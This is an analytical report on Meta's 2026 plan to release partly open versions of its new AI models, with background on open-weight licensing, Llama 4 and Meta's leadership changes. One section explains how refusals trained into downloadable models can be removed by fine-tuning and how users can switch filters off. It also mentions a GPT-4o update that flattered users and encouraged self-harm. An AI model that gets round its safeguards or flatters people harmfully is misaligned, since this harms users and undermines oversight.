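# Meta's April 2026 plan to release partly open versions of its new AI models

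## Open weights, open source and how Meta released Llama

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also develops large AI models. In February 2023 it began releasing a family of them, named Llama, that outsiders could download and run on their own computers. On 6 April 2026 the news site Axios reported that Meta would eventually release open versions of its next generation too, the first models from the group led by its Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang. Under the plan, Meta would keep some components and some of its largest models private and check for new safety risks before releasing anything.

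Such a release can be more or less open, depending on which parts of a model the company shares and on what terms. Meta and its critics had been arguing about this since 2023.

### What a developer can release or withhold

A trained AI model consists mostly of billions of numbers called weights. Training gradually adjusts them until the model's outputs fit the examples it learns from, so the finished weights hold what the model has learned. Running the model also requires a description of its architecture (how the weights combine to turn an input into an output) and inference code, the program that carries out the calculation. Anyone who has all three can run the model without its maker's help, and can change it.

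The developer can also release or withhold the training data, the code that processed the data and ran the training, and its own documentation and test results. If it offers the model as an online service, it usually also runs filters, which are separate programs that check what users send and what the model returns, and block what looks harmful. It also holds legal rights, so it can publish the weights and still restrict by licence what people do with them. A developer can decide on each of these separately, which is why the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* treats openness as a spectrum.

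The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides that spectrum into seven levels. The lowest is for models that nobody outside the company can use. Chatbots come next, followed by models with an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model on someone else's servers. All of these count as closed, even if customers can use the API to fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes). Llama 4 and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are one level higher because people can download their weights. Only the top level offers weights, data and code with no restriction on use.

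"Open source" has a stricter meaning. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also defined open-source AI. Under its definition, people must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. They must also get what they need to modify it properly: the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and detailed information about the training data. As a concession, the OSI doesn't require developers to publish data they cannot share, but they must describe all the data well enough that a skilled person could build a "substantially equivalent" system.

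| | Closed | Open-weight | Open source (OSI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer keeps them | Public can download them | Public can download them |
| Code | Developer keeps it | Usually only the code for running the model | All code, for training and running |
| Training data | Developer keeps it | Often no more than an outline | Full description, with sources for whatever others can obtain |
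| Filters around the model | Developer runs them | User decides | User decides |
| Permitted use | Developer's terms, which it can enforce by cutting off access | Whatever the licence allows | Any purpose |

### Total and active parameters

Developers give a model's size as its number of parameters, which for practical purposes means its weights. Many recent models have two such numbers, total and active parameters, because they use only some of their weights for each token (a word or a piece of one). For example, a toy model might have 10 weights that it always uses and four "experts", which are blocks of 10 weights each. If it uses one expert per token, it has 50 total parameters and 20 active ones.

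Llama 4 Maverick works the same way on a large scale. It uses 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, according to Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). Each token goes to one shared expert and to one of 128 others.

The number of active parameters largely determines how much computing each token takes, while the total number determines how much memory the model needs, since all the weights have to be loaded. Memory therefore limits who can run a model that anyone can download. Maverick's smaller sibling, Scout, has 109 billion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up about 55 gigabytes, so Meta could say that Scout fits on a single high-end Nvidia chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with two trillion parameters, compressed to the same degree, would need about thirteen such chips.

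### What changes once the weights are public

Open weights have uses that an API cannot match. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), users can run the model privately, adapt it to a task, pay only for the computing, and rely on a version that no provider can alter or retire. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also needs direct access to weights.

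All of this comes from the developer's loss of control, and so do the risks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops casual users, but copies stay in circulation.

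A company that releases a model for download also can't see how people use it. Meta tells developers in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* for Llama that it cannot view what they put into a downloaded model or what comes out. This appeals to companies with confidential data, but it also means that Meta cannot notice or ban someone who misuses the model.

Filters also can't be relied on once a model is released. Meta published one, Llama Guard, that developers could choose to attach to Llama 4. An honest developer may well want it, but Casper and colleagues write that anyone running the model themselves can trivially switch such tools off.

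The remaining safeguard is the refusals that developers train into the model itself, which further training can weaken. This sometimes happens by accident, when a user fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can at most hope to make the work onerous. The more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which filtering out text related to biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to learning the subject later than safeguards added after training did. But another team found that filtering did little for gpt-oss, and nobody knows how well it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

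People who favour release argue that one more open model adds little marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what existing technology already poses, if similar models are already available. This argument is reasonable for a model that only matches its rivals, but weak for the first open model to reach a new level of ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk and together add a great deal. However, keeping weights closed can hold back science and concentrate power in the companies that own the models.

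### The Llama licence

The first LLaMA came out on 24 February 2023, according to the encyclopaedia article *Llama (language model)*. It was only a foundation model, without the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Llama 2 followed in July 2023, and Meta presented it as open source. Tech Newsday's *Meta's Llama 2 license falls short of open source definition* (2023) identified two clauses that were inconsistent with that description. One barred users from training other language models with Llama 2, and the other required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta.

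The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* keeps the second clause, which requires companies to ask Meta for permission only if they had more than 700 million users in the calendar month before the model's release. A start-up that passes that number later is not affected. In practice, the clause covers a handful of technology giants, several of which compete with Meta.

New versions followed quickly. Meta (2024) dated the Llama 3 licence 18 April 2024. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) is dated 25 September, and the *Llama 3.3 Community License Agreement* (2024) is dated 6 December. With Llama 3.1, released between Llama 3 and Llama 3.2, Meta dropped the ban on using Llama's output to train other models, but required the name of any such model, if distributed, to begin with "Llama". Products that contained Llama had to display the words "Built with Llama". The licence also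 prohibited a list of uses, some of which went beyond obvious abuse. According to Meta's FAQ, for example, an electricity company may not use Llama to help manage a city's grid, because the list includes operating critical infrastructure.

From Llama 3.2 on, Meta also withheld rights to its multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from people living in the European Union and companies based there. Both downloadable Llama 4 models are multimodal, so developers in the EU had no rights to either. Meta cited "regulatory uncertainties" around the EU's AI Act, according to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models*.

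The OSI objected from the start, accusing Meta in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". It repeated the charge against the Llama 3 licences in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, adding that it did not need its new AI definition to reach this conclusion, because the older software definition already forbids discrimination against groups of users and fields of use.

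The OSI overstated its case when it wrote that the newer licences excluded everyone in the EU from using the model. The exclusion covered only multimodal models and exempted the end users of other companies' products. This does not affect the OSI's main criticism, because a licence with a list of forbidden uses still does not permit use for any purpose. Meta has come close to conceding this. It answers the question "Are Llama models open source?" in its FAQ by saying that they come under a "bespoke commercial license", without saying yes or no.

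A better licence would not have settled the matter either. Meta published the code for running Llama but not the code for training it. On data, Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* quotes little more than a general statement: a mix of public and licensed data with information from Meta's own products, including public Instagram and Facebook posts. The European Open Source AI Index, which checks models component by component, found no datasheet and no research paper for Llama 4. Measured against the OSI's three requirements, Llama 4 strictly meets none, since even the weights have to come under approved terms. "Open-weight" is the accurate word for it. Meta used that word itself in the Llama 4 announcement, though further down it also wrote of its "commitment to open source". (For Muse Spark Open, a later open-weight model, Meta wrote a new licence, the Muse Model License.)

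### Zuckerberg's case for openness in 2024

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made his fullest argument for the Llama policy in a July 2024 open letter, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". He argued that giving Llama away cost Meta little because the company did not make its money by selling access to models, whereas the same step would have cut into the revenue of a company like OpenAI. He also wanted to keep Meta from depending on a competitor's closed system, the way its apps had long depended on Apple's rules for the iPhone.

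Zuckerberg made two arguments about security. The first was that open models would prevent a few companies from controlling AI and let outsiders inspect the models for faults. The second was that rival states would steal closed models anyway, so secrecy would mostly keep them from universities and small firms.

The premise about theft was plausible but unproven. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though research suggested that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. Even if the premise is true, it only partly supports the argument, because a thief may well keep the weights secret, while publication makes them available to everybody.

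Sceptics thought Meta had come late to AI and hoped to open up the field by giving a powerful model away, according to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024). *Beyond the binary*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes the general strategy, in which a company makes a capability cheap and common to raise demand for whatever else it sells. This explanation is compatible with what Zuckerberg said. Both rest on the fact that Meta earned its money elsewhere, and both would be less convincing if Meta began to sell access to its models.

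Zuckerberg never promised to release everything. He said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in what AI could do might make it unsafe to open-source (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*).

### Llama 4 and Behemoth

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, making two models, Scout and Maverick, available for download and previewing a third, Behemoth. Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active. It was still in training, but Meta had already trained Maverick partly to imitate its outputs. Meta published no assessment of the new models against its own safety framework, which, as the Centre for Future Generations pointed out, did not commit the company to publishing one.

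In its announcement, Meta advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users who downloaded Maverick soon noticed that it lacked the chatty, emoji-filled style of the version they had voted for. Meta had entered a different, unreleased model that it had tuned for conversation. When LMArena scored the downloadable Maverick, the model ranked below several older ones, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

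Meta had a partial defence. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that LMArena's rules did not forbid customised versions and that the entry had the word "Experimental" in its name. Meta's announcement also attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". But LMArena wrote, in a statement reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and it changed its rules. I think LMArena had the stronger case, if only because the point of an open-weight release is that people get the model.

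The score also came from one of many variants Meta tested. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of LMArena's data, counted 27 private Meta variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, the month before the release, and 43 including those on the image leaderboard. Google, the next most active company, had ten. Because votes are noisy, some variants are likely to score above their true level by luck, so a developer that tests dozens and publishes the best result will look better than it is.

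Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's most prominent AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder covered the interview in *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving to found a start-up and had little reason to be kind, but his description fits the LMArena episode. By the same account, Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

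Meta never released Behemoth to the public. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training the model but held it back because of disappointing internal results. Testing stopped when Meta set up a new AI group, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), under Wang. OODA Loop's *Meta's New Superintelligence Lab Is Discussing Major A.I. Strategy Changes* repeats the report's central claim, based on two unnamed sources, that Wang and a few senior colleagues had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead.

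Meta replied that its position on open source was "unchanged" and that it would keep releasing leading open models. BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness* quotes the Meta spokesperson as adding, "We haven't released everything we've developed historically". After Meta reorganised MSL again, eMarketer's *Meta splits AI division, cancels frontier model, and braces for departures* reported that the company had cancelled a frontier model, most likely Behemoth.

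## The planning of Avocado and Mango, mid-2025 to March 2026

### The Scale AI deal and the new lab

After Llama 4's poor reception, Zuckerberg looked outside the company for new AI leaders. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, best known for labelling the data that developers such as Google and OpenAI use to train their models. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to join Meta.

Accounts of the price differ slightly. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) cited unnamed sources who put it at around $15 billion in cash. The Associated Press report *Meta ramps up AI efforts* (O'Brien, 2025) put it at $14.3 billion. The lower figure fits the other terms better, because Axios also reported that the deal valued Scale at more than $29 billion, and 49% of $29.2 billion is $14.3 billion. Meta's own figure doesn't settle the matter, because it combines Scale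 with the quarter's other investments of this kind. The finance chief, Susan Li, gave that total as $15.1 billion in Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025).

Meta's stake in Scale came without voting power and so did not give it control of the company, according to a Scale spokesperson cited in OODA Loop's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang confirms departure for Meta*. The people Meta hired were probably more important than the stake. CNBC's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025) described the $14.3 billion simply as money Meta spent to hire Wang and a handful of top engineers and researchers.

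Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) combined the company's existing AI model and product teams, its older research group FAIR, and a new lab for the next generation of models. Wang led MSL. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the code-hosting site GitHub, ran products and applied research, and Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, became chief scientist. Zuckerberg told investors in July that work on Llama 4.1 and 4.2 was going well and would continue alongside work on the next generation.

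The new lab, called TBD Lab, was deliberately small. Zuckerberg said on the same call that hundreds or thousands of people can work on an advertising system at once, but that research on superintelligence needs "the smallest group that can hold the whole thing in their head". According to CNBC's unnamed sources, TBD's members worked near Zuckerberg's office, operated like a separate start-up and were not on Workplace, the internal network where Meta's staff traditionally shared their work. Most employees therefore probably could not directly see what the lab was building, which is a reason to treat the later leaks with some caution.

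### The July 2025 letter

On 30 July 2025, the day of that investor call, Zuckerberg published an open letter titled *Personal Superintelligence*. He defined superintelligence on the call as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way, and wrote in the letter that it was now "in sight". He argued that others in the industry wanted to direct it centrally towards automating all valuable work, while Meta would give everyone a personal superintelligence that knew them well and helped them pursue their own goals, often through devices such as smart glasses.

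Zuckerberg wrote in the letter that the benefits of superintelligence should reach the world as broadly as possible, but warned of "novel safety concerns". In the only sentence about open source, he said that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

This committed Meta to very little. Zuckerberg did not identify the safety concerns, say how capable a model would have to be before Meta held it back, or explain who would decide. Nolan's Fortune article on the letter listed AI becoming "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society" as one of the risks. But Zuckerberg used that phrase in a later paragraph about the purposes people might choose for AI, and did not connect it with releasing models.

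The letter also differed from his 2024 argument in how the benefits would reach people. He had written in 2024 that open source would stop power from concentrating in a small number of companies. He now emphasised Meta's ability to deliver new technology to billions of people through its products, which a company can do without releasing any weights.

On the call, JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked Zuckerberg whether his thinking on open source had changed. Zuckerberg replied that it had not "particularly changed". He said Meta had always released some models and kept others, and he expected it to continue doing both while remaining a leader in open source. He gave two reasons for keeping models back. Some were becoming so big that few others could use them, so releasing them might be "primarily helping competitors". Developers would also have to take a different set of safety concerns seriously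 as they approached "real superintelligence".

The first of these reasons does not appear in the letter. It applied much sooner than the second, because Meta had already trained a model as large as Behemoth. The first reason is partly convincing, because few of the people Zuckerberg had said he wanted to help could run a model that size themselves. But cloud companies could run it and rent it out to them, and other developers could use it to train smaller models, as Meta had done for Maverick. The worry about competitors is also hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's 2024 claim that giving models away did Meta little harm.

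Outsiders mostly noticed the warning. The commentator M.G. Siegler quoted the passage and added, "Bye bye open source." Nolan wrote more cautiously that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open approach, which was the better reading, given what Zuckerberg told investors the same day. But Zuckerberg did talk about Llama less. CNBC noted that he had devoted a section of his opening remarks to it on the January 2025 earnings call, and mentioned the name only once in October.

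### The December reports

On 9 December 2025 CNBC reported that Meta was developing a successor to Llama, codenamed Avocado, inside TBD Lab. Bloomberg published *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) the next day. Both reports relied on anonymous sources and said that the model might be closed. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly working on a new AI model called 'Avocado'* pointed out that neither said Meta had decided this. CNBC's sources also said that many employees had expected Avocado before the end of 2025, and that the plan was now the first quarter of 2026. A Meta spokesperson, commenting only on the schedule, told CNBC that there had been "no meaningful timing changes".

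The Wall Street Journal reported on the second model, Mango. On 18 December, Wang and Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, took questions from employees about the company's plans. According to The Decoder's *Meta preps "Mango" and "Avocado" AI models for 2026*, which summarised the Journal's report, Wang said that Mango would focus on visual content and that Meta had designed Avocado, the language model, to excel at programming. Meta planned to release both in the first half of 2026. Ammon News' *Meta is developing a new image and video model* reports that Wang also spoke of exploring "world models", which learn from visual information and use it to reason, plan and act.

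According to *Meta Platforms developing Mango AI for images and videos* (Gülen, 2025), the Journal got these details from people who attended the session. The details are second-hand, but they are better evidence than most leaks because they report what a named executive told a room of employees. Meta had not publicly announced either model.

If Mango turned out to be a good video model, it would presumably also let Meta improve Vibes, the feed of short AI-generated videos it had launched in September, without depending on suppliers. Vibes had launched with models from Black Forest Labs and Midjourney. CNBC reported that observers widely considered it inferior to OpenAI's Sora 2, and former employees said Meta had rushed it out.

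Meta's executives said little on the record over the winter. At a press briefing in Davos in January 2026, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth called MSL's models "very good" and said the team was not quite six months into the work. He did not say which models he meant, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis.

### Why Meta might have closed Avocado

Bloomberg described Zuckerberg as turning the company towards a model that customers would pay to use. This was a change from the July call, when he did not include selling access to models among Meta's five business opportunities in AI. The five he listed were better advertising, more engaging apps, messaging for businesses, the Meta AI assistant, and devices such as glasses.

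Meta's spending makes this explanation credible, even though it came from unnamed people. In October the company raised its 2025 capital spending forecast to between $70 billion and $72 billion, and in January it planned to spend $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026, according to Reuters. KeyBanc analysts wrote in November that Meta had entered 2025 as an AI winner but now faced more questions about its return on investment. Charging for access would bring in revenue directly, but it would be harder if any cloud company could download the same model and sell access for less.

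CNBC's unnamed sources said that some people at Meta were upset that R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had incorporated parts of Llama's architecture, and that this had strengthened the view that Meta should overhaul its strategy. Bloomberg opened with the commercial motive instead, and the Journal's story was about the product roadmap.

The complaint about architecture is a weak reason to withhold weights, because a rival can copy an architecture without them. DeepSeek's smaller models are a better example of how releasing weights can help a rival. An article on the site CCStartup describes them as distilled variants of R1 built on Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. This means that DeepSeek took existing models whose weights it could download and improved them by training them to imitate R1's outputs. Meta had released Llama so that others could build on it, but some at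 Meta may well have regretted how much this helped a competitor.

Wagner and Griffin (2025) reported for Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, that Meta's TBD Lab was distilling from three families of open-weight models (Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss) to help train Avocado. The Los Angeles Times reprinted the story as *Inside Meta's gamble on monetizable AI tech*. If the sources were right, Meta was using its rivals' open models to build one that it might keep closed.

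Wagner and Griffin also reported that Wang advocated closed models. This matched the earlier accounts of discussions within MSL, but it again came from unnamed people, not from Wang.

CNBC's sources said the failure of Llama 4 was a significant catalyst for Zuckerberg's change of direction. The failure explains the new leadership better than it explains a closed model, since a disappointing model is not in itself a reason to withhold the next one. It may have contributed indirectly, because a company benefits from open release partly through the developers who adopt and improve its model, and Llama 4 had failed to attract them.

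### The delay and the talk of licensing Gemini

On 12 March 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta had postponed Avocado's release from March to at least May. Slashdot's *Meta Delays Rollout of New AI Model After Performance Concerns* reproduces part of the article. The article relied on three people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*. The three said that in internal tests Avocado had beaten Meta's previous model and Google's Gemini 2.5, from March 2025, but not Gemini 3.0, from November 2025. It trailed the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in logical reasoning, programming and writing. The weakness in programming must have been especially unwelcome, because Wang had wanted Avocado to excel at it.

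A Reuters source also placed Avocado between the two Gemini models, but this is modest support because the source may also have spoken to the Times. If the accounts are accurate, Avocado had reached a level that Google had passed four to twelve months earlier. That would be respectable for a lab less than a year old, but well short of the frontier that Zuckerberg had promised to push. The reports gave no scores, so outsiders could not tell whether the gap was closer to four months or to twelve.

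The Times' sources also said that the leaders of Meta's AI division had discussed temporarily licensing Gemini to power the company's AI products but had not reached a decision. Such a deal would have made Meta dependent on a competitor, which Zuckerberg had wanted to avoid in 2024. In retelling the story, The Next Web (2026) wrote that Avocado had fallen short of Gemini 2.5 as well and that Gemini might power Avocado itself, neither of which the Times had reported.

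Meta's spokesman, whom The American Bazaar names as Dave Arnold, replied that the next model would be good but, more importantly, would "show the rapid trajectory we're on". Zuckerberg had told investors almost the same thing in January, so Meta had been publicly lowering expectations before the leak. Meta's reply did not address the test results or the licensing talks.

| Date of report | When Avocado was expected | Who said so |
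|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Unnamed people, to CNBC |
| 10 December 2025 | Spring 2026 | Unnamed people, to Bloomberg |
| December 2025, after the staff session | First half of 2026 | Wang, to employees; unnamed attendees told the Wall Street Journal |
| 12 March 2026 | May at the earliest | Unnamed people, to the New York Times |
| 12 March 2026 | May or June | An unnamed person, to Reuters |

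Meta had not given a public date for Avocado in any of these statements, so the delay was relative to its internal plans. In July 2025 Zuckerberg had said only that the next generation of models would push the frontier "in the next year or so". A release in May or June 2026 would still have met that timetable and the one Wang gave employees in December.

### Expectations at the start of April

By then some outsiders were treating it as settled that Avocado would be closed, although the original reports had said only that it might be. The CCStartup article, for example, called a closed model an "economic relief" after Meta's heavy investment. No Meta executive had confirmed in the reports that Avocado would be closed. Zuckerberg's fullest public explanation was still his July 2025 answer to investors that Meta would release some models and keep others.

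Commentators also doubted that Meta had a clear direction. PYMNTS's *Meta's Avocado Delay Puts $135 Billion AI Bet Under Scrutiny* tied the postponement to the company's spending. On 2 April, four days before Axios's report, The Next Web argued that the setbacks raised questions about Meta's long-term AI strategy. Meta was already planning another model, codenamed Watermelon, according to The Decoder, but some people who wanted open models had begun to look elsewhere. One commenter on Slashdot's summary thought Llama 3 had been Meta's last good model and expected Google's Gemma 4 to be the next good American one.

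## The April 2026 report and Wang's case for an open American alternative

Axios' *Scoop: Meta to open source versions of its next AI models* came out on 6 April, when many people expected Avocado to be closed. It presented Wang as a supporter of open models, although Bloomberg's sources had described him in December as an advocate of closed ones. Both descriptions may be accurate, because Meta planned to launch its new models, "eventually" offer open versions of them, and keep some of the largest to itself.

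### What Axios reported

The article is short and quotes nobody at Meta directly. Axios wrote that it "has learned" of the plan for open versions but did not say how, and it attributed most of the details to unnamed sources.

| Claim | Credited to | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Meta will eventually offer versions of the new models under an open source licence | No stated source | Which models, which licence, what date |
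| It will keep some pieces proprietary | Unnamed sources | Which pieces |
| It will first make sure that the open versions don't add new levels of safety risk | Unnamed sources | How Meta would test this, and against what baseline |
| Some of the largest new models will remain proprietary | Unnamed sources, on what Wang "has indicated" | Which ones, and why |
| The models may trail rivals in places but will have strengths that appeal to consumers | Unnamed sources | Which areas |
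| Meta reaches more people than its rivals do, through free apps | Meta | How many of them use its AI |
| The strategy looks like a hedge | The journalist's own interpretation | Whether Meta saw it that way |

Meta planned to release the weights "eventually", which could have meant in May or two years later. The timing matters to developers because Avocado reportedly already trailed Google's best model, so an open version released a year after the closed one would probably be well behind.

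"Versions" is almost as vague. It could mean the full model with something removed, a smaller model trained to imitate it, or an old model that Meta no longer needs. Axios also didn't name any models. Readers could safely assume the plan covered Avocado, but had less reason to assume it covered Mango.

Meta had for years called Llama open source under licences that the Open Source Initiative rejected. A journalist may well have used the phrase "open source license" in Meta's sense, so it didn't show that the terms would be any freer than before.

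How much it mattered that Meta would keep "some pieces" depends on what they were. If the sources meant things like Llama's training code and training data, which Meta had never released, the plan was no more restrictive than the old policy. If they meant parts of the model itself, such as the components that handle images or speech, developers would get a weaker product than the users of Meta's own apps.

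The safety condition was that the open versions not add "new levels" of risk, but Axios did not report the baseline. A model that gave more help with biological weapons than Llama 4 did, but no more than a Chinese model anyone could already download, would fail if the baseline were Llama 4 and pass if it were the Chinese model. Meta published fuller rules, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, the same month. The condition also had practical consequences. Wang later told Bloomberg that Avocado, by then renamed Muse Spark, had "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, particularly in biology, according to Telecomlive's *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy*.

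When Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April, it confirmed what the sources had said about the model's weaknesses. An executive conceded that the model did not set a new state of the art, and the company acknowledged a gap in coding, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026). So the sources knew what Meta's leaders thought. They had lowered expectations and explained the strategy sympathetically two days before the launch, so they may have been speaking with Meta's approval. If so, the article is good evidence of the plan Meta wanted people to hear about, but weaker evidence that Meta would carry it out.

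Axios called the plan a "hedge" in its own commentary, labeled "Our thought bubble". It suggested that Meta would be open enough to win over developers but closed where its biggest models gave it a competitive edge. The article quotes no source giving a reason for withholding the largest models, but Axios's interpretation is plausible because Zuckerberg had told investors in July 2025 that releasing very large models might mainly help competitors.

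### How the claims hardened

Other sites repeated the story with less caution. The Decoder's *Meta plans to open-source parts of its new AI models* said that "the largest models won't be made publicly available either". Axios had made the weaker claim that *some* of the largest would remain proprietary. That left room for Meta to open others of that size, and a proprietary model can still be available to the public, as Muse Spark was two days later in the Meta AI app. The Decoder also wrote that Meta knew its models "won't match" the competition in every area, while Axios had written "may not".

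SiliconANGLE's *Meta developing open-source versions of upcoming AI models* (2026), published the same evening, was more careful about timing, noting that it was not known whether the open versions would launch alongside the closed ones. But it interpreted "pieces" as features, reporting that the open models would lack some that the closed ones had. It gave safety as one reason for the omissions, and took this as a hint that Avocado would be good at writing cybersecurity code. The Axios article supports none of these inferences. It listed the proprietary pieces and the safety check as separate conditions, and did not mention cybersecurity.

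SiliconANGLE was more credible when it openly guessed at what Meta might leave out. Meta could reduce the number of parameters, or release a model that had not gone through the later stages of training, as it had done with the first LLaMA. The site's other guess, that Meta might drop some of the "experts" inside the model, is less likely. Maverick's 128 experts are parts of one network that Meta trained as a whole, although the site described them as separate networks for separate tasks. Removing some would normally damage the model unless Meta trained it further.

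Axios also made its own claim stronger. On 8 April it wrote that Meta planned to release a version of Muse Spark under an open-source licence, "as Axios first reported". Its first article had named no model and had included the word "eventually", which the new one dropped. Zuckerberg promised less on the record that day, writing on Threads that the Muse family would include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). His post did not commit Meta to opening Muse Spark in particular, though Meta did release a model called Muse Spark Open in October.

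### Wang's argument

Axios gave Wang's reasons in outline and second-hand. They amount to four premises:

1. OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly concentrate on governments and businesses.
2. Meta builds for consumers and wants people all over the world to use its models.
3. Distributing models widely democratises access to the latest AI.
4. Developers should have an American model that is open to them.

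From these it is supposed to follow that Meta should release open versions of its models.

Wang had not made this argument publicly. He had "basically been in hiding" since joining Meta, according to Core Memory's podcast *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026), which presented its 13 May interview as the first time he had spoken about the new model. The best source for his own words before April is the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) transcript *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), from an event at the Washington think tank on 1 May 2025, when he still ran Scale.

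Wang said there that American technology should be "as widely distributed as possible throughout the globe", almost the same words that Axios used for Meta's aim eleven months later. He gave an economic reason, and he also argued that AI carries the values of the people and the political system that produce it, so exporting American AI also exports democratic values. However, he was answering a question about international technical standards, not open models. A company can distribute technology widely and keep it closed, as Apple has done with the iPhone.

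He also called China's open models, DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen, "world-class", and considered them a match for leading American models even though the Chinese labs had less computing power. As a remedy, he proposed to the CSIS audience that the United States achieve "data dominance", meaning more and better data than its adversaries, rather than an American open model. The country would do this through what he called feedback loops, by putting AI to use quickly and learning from the results.

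This theory fits Meta's apps much better than open weights. When people use Meta AI in WhatsApp, Meta can see what they ask and where the model fails, but it learns nothing directly from a model that someone runs on their own computer. If Wang still believed in 2026 that feedback loops determine who wins, he had reason both to want wide distribution and to keep the best models closed.

The first premise, Wang's remark about OpenAI and Anthropic, is better understood as a description of the market, in which Meta could win the customers its rivals were neglecting. Axios' summary could suggest that he disapproved of rivals who served governments, but at the CSIS event he spoke of a "moral imperative" to support national security. Scale itself was a defence contractor, and was then building Thunderforge, a system that uses AI agents for military planning, with the Pentagon's innovation unit and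 its Indo-Pacific command.

### Using a model and controlling it

The first premise was roughly right about the market. The commentator M.G. Siegler, who doubted most of the plan, agreed that OpenAI was easing off consumer products to compete with Anthropic for business customers. In *Meta's "Open"-ish New AI Models*, he wrote that this might leave Meta "a bit of an opening", but that OpenAI was not abandoning consumers, so Meta would still have to compete for them.

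The third premise is harder to accept, because "access" can mean either using a model through Meta's apps or having its weights. A person who asks Meta AI a question in WhatsApp can use a model for free, without special hardware. But Meta decides which model answers, what the filters block and when either changes. It also reserved the option to limit how much people could use Muse Spark, and Axios warned that Meta's privacy policy set few limits on what the company could do with the data they shared. A developer who has the weights avoids Meta's control and these privacy risks, but needs a computer big enough to run the model.

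Developers had valued Llama for that second kind of access. *Zuckerberg Ate His Own Open-Source Manifesto* (2026), a personal blog post written after Muse Spark's launch, attributes Llama's adoption to people being able to download, compress and fine-tune it, and run it offline. Users can't do any of these things with an assistant inside a messaging app.

According to Axios, Meta replied that it still reached users more broadly than its rivals because it built AI into WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram. This is true, but that reach doesn't depend on releasing weights. Meta could offer a closed model to billions of people, and few WhatsApp users would notice if it released the weights. Broad reach is a good reason to offer a free assistant, but it gives Meta hardly any reason to release weights.

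Wang could have presented open weights as part of a plan to reach as many people as possible. Outside developers can take an open model to users whom Meta's apps serve badly, such as hospitals that are not allowed to send patient records to another company, or speakers of a language that Meta has neglected. Axios did not report that Wang made this argument.

### Whether developers needed an American open model

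Only the fourth premise requires Meta to release weights. Siegler objected that American developers already had open models to choose from. Google had just released a new version of Gemma, and OpenAI had published open weights in 2025. *Zuckerberg Ate His Own Open-Source Manifesto* gave another example from the same week. Arcee, an American start-up with 26 employees, had released an open reasoning model with 400 billion parameters, the same size as Llama 4 Maverick, on a budget of $20 million.

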